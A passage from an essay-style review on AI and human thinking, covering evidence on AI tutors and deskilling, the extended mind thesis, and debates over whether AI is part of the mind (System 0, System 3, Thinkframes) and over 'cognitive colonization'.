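But some AI tutors have improved learning, so comfort and growth aren't simply opposed. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) tested one with 194 physics students at Harvard University. Each student learned one topic at home with the AI tutor and another in an interactive class. They learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time, and reported being more engaged and motivated. The researchers had given the tutor worked solutions and told it to reveal one step at a time. Students took the test soon after each lesson, so the result doesn't show how much they retained.

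More structure seems to help in other settings too. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), people learned about half a standard deviation more in the short term from a structured AI learning environment than from a plain assistant. Its advantage over an AI told to act as a teacher was smaller and could be due to chance. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with detection software later performed better colonoscopies, though they studied only six doctors.

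Effort alone doesn't produce learning either. The developers who kept asking the AI to fix their code spent the most time and learned the least. They put too little effort into understanding why the code failed. An AI tutor can spare students much useless effort, such as searching for the right page or staying stuck on a misprint, and still leave the reasoning to them. The paradox is therefore a fair warning about assistants that hand over finished answers, but it doesn't describe AI in general well.

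The good and bad results differ most clearly in whether the AI replaces the step a person is trying to learn. Hints and explanations leave that step to the person, and so does working on a problem alone before asking for help. Wu and colleagues cite similar evidence from chess research by Poulidis and colleagues, where the effects of AI help depended on whether it told players what to do or only directed their attention. The AI's accuracy also matters, because beginners are unlikely to notice when it is wrong. Most of this evidence comes from people who chose how to use the AI, so the next step would be to randomly assign how people use it and test everyone again weeks later.

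Whether a missing skill matters depends on what the person will have to do later. Few people need to do long division without a calculator, but developers who let AI write their code still have to notice when it is wrong. Finding errors was the skill in which Shen and Tamkin's AI users fell furthest behind the people who had worked without AI. Having an assistant always available doesn't solve that problem, because its user needs the skill to check its work.

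## Is the AI part of the mind or a source outside it?

Someone who has an AI assistant available all day may come to rely on it much as they rely on their own memory. The System 0 proposal treats AI used in this way as part of the person's mind. Shaw and Nave describe AI as a reasoner outside the person, which they call System 3, and other writers describe it as an environment that many people share. All agree that AI changes what people think but disagree about where the mind ends.

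### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a tool can be part of a person's mind. They begin with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape mentally takes about a second, while rotating it with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not just to position it. If a brain implant rotated the shape, we would call that thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently. Their parity principle is that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would readily call it thinking if it happened inside the head.

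Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is about belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and also goes to 53rd Street. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed it too, even before he opened the notebook, because the notebook guides his actions as memory guides Inga's. On their view, if he had written "51st Street" by mistake, his belief would have been different even if his brain were exactly the same.

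A critic could say that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns where the museum is by reading it. Clark and Chalmers answer that this adds a needless step to every explanation of what Otto does, just as it would be needless to explain Inga's trip by saying that she believed the address was in her memory.

They list four features that make the notebook a clear case:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
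- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts what he reads automatically.
- He wrote the information down because he had consciously accepted it at the time.

Clark and Chalmers call the fourth feature, past conscious acceptance, arguable because people may be able to acquire beliefs they never consciously accepted. AI also differs most from the notebook on this feature, since Otto reads back what he has already accepted, while a chatbot's user usually reads something new. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail on several counts except for people who were unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting, a description that fits many more people now.

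Automatic acceptance is an awkward condition for counting AI as part of the mind. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that accepting AI output automatically is the main way people and AI make mistakes together. Under this condition, a language model would be part of a careless user's mind but only a tool that a careful user consults. The paper prefers the term "AI extenders", from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, which covers AI that extends people's abilities even if they do not accept its output automatically.

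In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Andy Clark argues that people naturally build hybrid thinking systems that include non-biological parts. This is a good reason not to treat reliance on AI as unnatural, but it doesn't show that a particular chatbot meets the conditions that Otto's notebook meets. According to New Scientist, Clark thinks that extending the mind is neither good nor bad in itself, but worries about depending on online services that could become unavailable. That worry follows from his theory, because anyone whose mind extended into an online service would lose part of their mind in an outage.

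### Eight dimensions and an email assistant

The System 0 proposal relies less on the parity principle than on a later approach. In *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems* (Heersmink, 2014), the philosopher Richard Heersmink points out that tools are often useful because they work differently from the brain. Memories blend and interfere with one another, for example, while notes stay as they are. He asks how closely a person and a tool work together, measured on eight dimensions, rather than whether the tool resembles something in the head.

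Suppose an office manager has used an AI email assistant every day for two years. It ranks her inbox, summarises long threads and drafts replies in her style.

| Dimension | What it measures | The email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow | How much information passes between person and tool, and in which directions | High: it learns from her edits, and she builds on its drafts |
| Reliability | Whether the tool is there when needed | High, except during outages |
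| Durability | How long and how often she uses it | High |
| Trust | Whether she takes its information to be true | Mixed: she accepts the ranking but rereads the drafts |
| Procedural transparency | How little effort and attention it takes to use | High |
| Informational transparency | How easily she understands what it shows her | High: the summaries are in plain English |
| Individualization | How far the tool fits this particular person | High |
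| Transformation | How far use has changed her brain, her skills or the tool | The tool has adapted to her, but only a test could show how she has changed |

She trusts the ranking more than the drafts, so the same assistant may be closely integrated with her thinking for ranking but not for drafting. A single score for the whole product would be misleading.

Heersmink also sets no threshold that a tool must reach to count as part of the mind. He regards a tool that scores high on every dimension as an obvious case of an extended mind and one that scores low on every dimension as merely an aid, with a large grey area between them. He declines to rank the dimensions by importance and says explicitly that they are not necessary and sufficient conditions. Chiriatti and colleagues nevertheless argue that AI satisfies "key conditions" for integration, and Ganapini and colleagues call the overall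 pattern "sufficient" to make System 0 an extension of the mind, though the latter add that they can't fully justify this approach in their paper. Heersmink's dimensions can support the claim that the manager and her assistant work closely together, but the conclusion that the assistant is part of her mind needs a further argument.

### Easy to use, hard to inspect

The System 0 proposal lists transparency among the conditions that AI meets, but it also includes a warning that AI is opaque. These claims are compatible because they concern different kinds of transparency. Procedural transparency means that a person can use a tool without thinking about how to use it, as an experienced driver uses a dashboard map. Informational transparency means that the person easily understands what the tool shows. Most people can read a weathervane, for example, but reading a brain scan takes training.

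Neither requires knowing how the tool works inside. The manager can use her inbox effortlessly and understand every summary without knowing why one message came first. A requirement to understand the inner workings would exclude the brain itself, since nobody knows in detail how their own brain retrieves a name.

An AI can be "transparent" in Heersmink's sense even if its user has no idea what the AI's goals are. The System 0 paper recommends transparency as a design principle in a different and more demanding sense, that users should understand how the AI influences them.

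Opacity is a bigger problem for trust. Heersmink describes an Australian television advert in which a parent shops from a list on a phone while a child at home adds things to it. The parent trusts the list because they think nobody has tampered with it. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe information that someone else had put in his notebook, and gave no firm answer. The question matters much more for an inbox, because the company that runs it can change how it ranks messages at any time.

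Ganapini and colleagues also take it as a sign of integration when people experience an AI's output as their own. The extended mind thesis doesn't require this. Otto knows he is reading a notebook, and Clark and Chalmers argue that how it feels to retrieve a belief makes no difference.

### Does a cause become a part?

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa are the best-known critics of the extended mind. Their *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They object that interacting with a thinker, however closely, doesn't make a thing part of the thinking, just as a pianist may affect every note a singer sings without being part of her voice.

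*the extended mind and coupling* (2015) applies this to Otto. His notebook may help him remember, but it does not follow that the remembering takes place partly in the notebook. Adams and Aizawa also think that nobody can settle such cases without a "mark of the cognitive", an account of what makes a process mental. They accept that minds could extend beyond the brain and deny only that minds actually do, as Piredda (2017) explains in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*.

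One reply from defenders is that the parts of a thinking thing don't have to think. No single brain cell knows that 2 + 2 = 4, so a pencil doesn't have to know it to be part of a mind. *Dissolving the Causal-Constitution Fallacy* argues that things can make up a whole over time as well as at a single moment. A conversation, for example, is made up of remarks that cause one another, so something can be both a cause and a part. This shows only that a notebook could be both a cause of someone's thinking and a part of it.

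The best reply is that Clark and Chalmers relied on more than close interaction. They argued that the notebook plays the same role in Otto's life as memory plays in Inga's, and that playing this role makes something a belief. A critic then has to say what else a belief needs.

This reply is hard to use in defense of System 0, because the argument for System 0 mostly replaces similarity of role with Heersmink's dimensions of integration. Heersmink warns against inferring that anything that complements the brain is part of the mind, since far too many things would qualify. The objection is therefore stronger against System 0 than against Otto's notebook.

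They could return to the parity principle and argue that if deciding which messages deserve attention counts as thinking when a brain does it, it also counts when an inbox does it. By the same argument, a human secretary who sorts the post would be part of the employer's mind. Clark and Chalmers accept something close to this, suggesting that a person's beliefs might be "embodied in one's secretary". Readers who find that absurd have a reason to reject the argument for the inbox as well.

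### Thinkframes

Francesco Branda proposed a third view of AI, which he calls Thinkframes. A Thinkframe combines the outputs of several AI systems with people's habits and shared knowledge, and guides what a group notices and how its members interpret it. One example is a social network, with its recommendations, moderation rules and page design. Guido Cassinadri, who developed the idea in 2026, says that Thinkframes affect individual minds without being part of them.

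| | System 0 | System 3 | Thinkframes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI is | Part of the individual thinker | A reasoner outside the person | An environment that many people share |
| Typical case | A personalised inbox or feed | A question to a chatbot | A social network |
| Main worry | Other people's goals shape thinking from within | People accept answers without scrutiny | Everyone comes to interpret things in the same way |
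| Remedy, according to Ganapini and colleagues | Something beyond vigilance and reform | More careful users | More varied sources and regulated algorithms |

Ganapini and colleagues object that an environment is shared, whereas AI adapts to each user. But an environment can adapt to one person, as a house does when its heating adjusts to the owner's routine. The group also says that Thinkframes make the individual seem passive, but people act within environments and change them.

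Bianchini (2026) makes a better criticism in *Where and How AI Shapes our Thinking is the Key Point*, arguing that Branda has to explain what exactly AI contributes and how a Thinkframe differs from distributed cognition. Psychologists already use that term for how groups think with shared equipment, such as a crew navigating a ship. Bianchini also sees an advantage in the Thinkframe idea, because a flow of information that many people use is more likely to attract critical scrutiny than one person's exchange with an AI.

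The three views could all be right about different things, since the same person can ask a chatbot a question, read a personalised feed and belong to an online community. The views conflict only when their supporters claim to describe AI's influence as a whole. Ganapini and colleagues do this when they call System 0 the mechanism that produces the effects the other two views describe.

### Can you surrender to yourself?

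Ganapini and colleagues argue that Shaw and Nave contradict themselves by saying that people surrender to AI while calling it "System 3," a system of the mind alongside Systems 1 and 2. "We don't surrender epistemically to ourselves," they write, so anything people surrender to must be outside the mind, and "System 3" is the wrong name for AI.

This is a fair complaint about the name, but it does little to weaken the theory, because Shaw and Nave define System 3 as external. People may also be able to surrender to themselves. Someone who accepts System 1's answer of "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem with little scrutiny is doing what Shaw and Nave would call surrender if the answer had come from an AI.

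System 0 faces a similar problem, as its authors acknowledge, because it is unclear how AI could threaten a person if it is part of that person's mind. They reply that a part of the mind threatens a person when it keeps producing judgements that the person would reject on reflection, as implicit bias does. A manager who believes in treating applicants equally may still feel more at ease with people like himself, and we would still regard that reaction as his own.

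The comparison shows that a part of the mind can work against the whole. It also creates a difficulty, because the authors don't want to call implicit bias colonization. They therefore distinguish "native" parts of the mind from "integrated" ones. System 1 is native because it developed with the person through biology, experience and upbringing. System 0 is integrated because it joined a mind that already existed. They compare it to a naturalised citizen, who is fully a citizen but became one by a different route.

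Their definition of "native" is a problem because it rests partly on history and partly on location. They call nativeness "a claim about the substrate", so anything realised in the brain is native and AI never can be, even for someone who grew up with it. A man might learn as a child, from a dictator's schoolbooks, to despise a neighbouring people. The prejudice would serve someone else's interests, he would take it for his own opinion, and he might reject it if he knew where it came from. Yet under their definition it is native because it is in his brain, so it can't be colonization.

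The same definition undermines the authors' preferred evidence, the bias that remains after the AI is removed. That bias is in the person's brain, so it is native by their own test.

Who has control explains the difference better than whether the influence is inside or outside the mind. The company that runs the manager's inbox can keep changing its ranking, but the dictator can't rewrite what the man learned forty years ago. Continuing control by someone else is an equally good reason to worry about AI whether the AI is part of the mind or outside it.

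### The four conditions of colonization

Ganapini and colleagues say that AI colonizes a mind when four conditions hold together. In the case of the email assistant, they would be:

1. **Integration:** the manager relies on the ranking out of habit and takes its judgements as her own.
2. **Outside direction:** the company decides what the ranking aims at, such as keeping her in the app.
3. **Misalignment:** she would reject that aim if she thought about it.
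4. **Opacity:** she can't see the aim while she is using the inbox.

The assistant can quickly find the messages she needs while also working towards an aim she would not accept. The authors think that earlier philosophers overlooked this possibility because they had in mind passive tools like Otto's notebook, which contains only what Otto wants to remember.

The paper states the integration condition in two different ways. In the text, the system must have become part of the mind, but the summary table requires only "downstream incorporation", meaning that people adopt the system's judgements as their own and keep them afterwards, as a student can with a teacher's opinions. All four conditions in the table could therefore hold even if AI were entirely outside the mind.

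Ganapini and colleagues admit that cognitive colonization is not yet "an already cleanly isolated empirical kind", and offer it as a theoretical idea with a proposed set of symptoms. Those symptoms do not yet distinguish it from what Ryan Timms and David Spurrett call "hostile scaffolding", external support that works against the person who uses it. Ganapini and colleagues reserve "colonization" for cases where the support has become part of the mind. Unless researchers can identify those cases independently, the concept of hostile scaffolding describes the same danger with fewer assumptions.

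Misalignment is the easiest condition to study. Researchers could tell people the aim of their feed or inbox, offer a version with a different aim, and record which they choose. The conditions also cast doubt on the claim that reforming platforms would not be enough. If the company replaced its aim with one the manager accepts on reflection, the misalignment would end, and so would the colonization, by the authors' own definition. She might keep some habits she had acquired, but she could unlearn them.

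### What could tell the three views apart

The System 0 researchers hope to measure how integrated an AI is with a person's thinking by taking the AI away. Ganapini and colleagues expect people who lose it to do worse, feel disoriented and be surprised at how much they had depended on it. Besides experiments, Riva suggests studying natural breakdowns, such as a sudden change in how a platform ranks its content.

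Agarwal and Sen's search experiment is one of the closest things to such a test so far, and its results count against the prediction. People who lost Google's AI Overviews were no less satisfied, and few reported noticing a change. The removal was mild because they still had Google's ordinary results, but the Overviews hardly qualify as part of the mind by the System 0 proposal's own signs of integration.

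A drop in performance after losing the AI wouldn't settle whether it was part of the mind either. Clark and Chalmers say that removing an external part lowers a person's competence just as removing part of the brain would, but taking away a carpenter's saw also lowers the carpenter's competence. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (Zhao, 2026) tries to distinguish integration from ordinary tool use by requiring, among other things, that the AI learns how this particular user makes decisions, that the two adapt to each other over at least six months, and that losing the AI does more harm than switching to an equivalent one.

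Suppose the manager handles 60 messages an hour with her own assistant, 55 with an equally good one that doesn't know her, and 35 with none. She handles 25 fewer if the assistant is removed and 5 fewer if it is swapped, so she meets the last requirement. But an accountant with a calculator would meet it too, since a new calculator works as well as the old one and the accountant would do far worse without any. The drop after a swap is more informative, because it shows how much the manager depends on her own assistant in particular. Even so, replacing a secretary of twenty years might slow her down more.

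Zhao expresses the mutual adaptation as a formula:

*I*(*H*; *A*) > τ

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about the state of the human (*H*) from the state of the AI (*A*), and τ is a threshold. Mutual information tracks how closely two things vary together, but it can't show that one is part of the other. Two chess rivals who have studied each other for years would also score highly. Zhao concludes that AI can become part of the mind because he assumes functionalism, the view that a mental process is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. Someone who rejects functionalism can accept all his measurements and still deny his conclusion.

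Zhao also proposes a useful test for telling a harmless transfer of work from deskilling, which researchers can run without deciding whether the AI is part of the mind. If the work has only moved to the AI, the person and the AI together should do at least as well as the person once did alone. If the person has lost skill, both the person alone and the pair will do worse on new kinds of problems.

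Other experiments could compare the ways AI influences people. If System 3 covered all of them, AI would affect people only when they consulted it, and the studies of displayed advice and generated images already count against that. To test for Thinkframes, researchers could change the feeds of most pupils in some schools and leave the rest unchanged. If pupils whose feeds had not changed also began to think differently, the cause would be the shared environment. If only the pupils with changed feeds did, and personalised feeds had more effect than identical ones, that would support System 0's emphasis on the individual.

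None of this would show whether the AI was part of anyone's mind. Two psychologists could agree about what happens when people get an AI, lose it, swap it or are warned about it, and still disagree about whether to call it part of the mind or an outside cause. Clark and Chalmers would say that calling it part of the mind matters to science because it encourages researchers to study person and tool as one system. Studying them that way is often useful, but researchers can do it without believing that the tool is part of the mind.

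Whether AI is part of the mind might matter more to ethics. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person, so a company that withdrew an assistant might be doing something like injuring its users. But *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that even if AI only supports people's reasoning from outside, anyone who disrupts that support needs a reason in proportion to the harm.

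Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) draw a more radical conclusion in *AI as Part of Self*. They argue that constraining AI as an external system can't make it safe, and that designers should instead help people and AI regulate each other. Their practical advice is sensible, including that AI should signal uncertainty and that people should keep responsibility for goals and values. But a device that is part of a person can still be subject to outside control, just as regulators inspect pacemakers.
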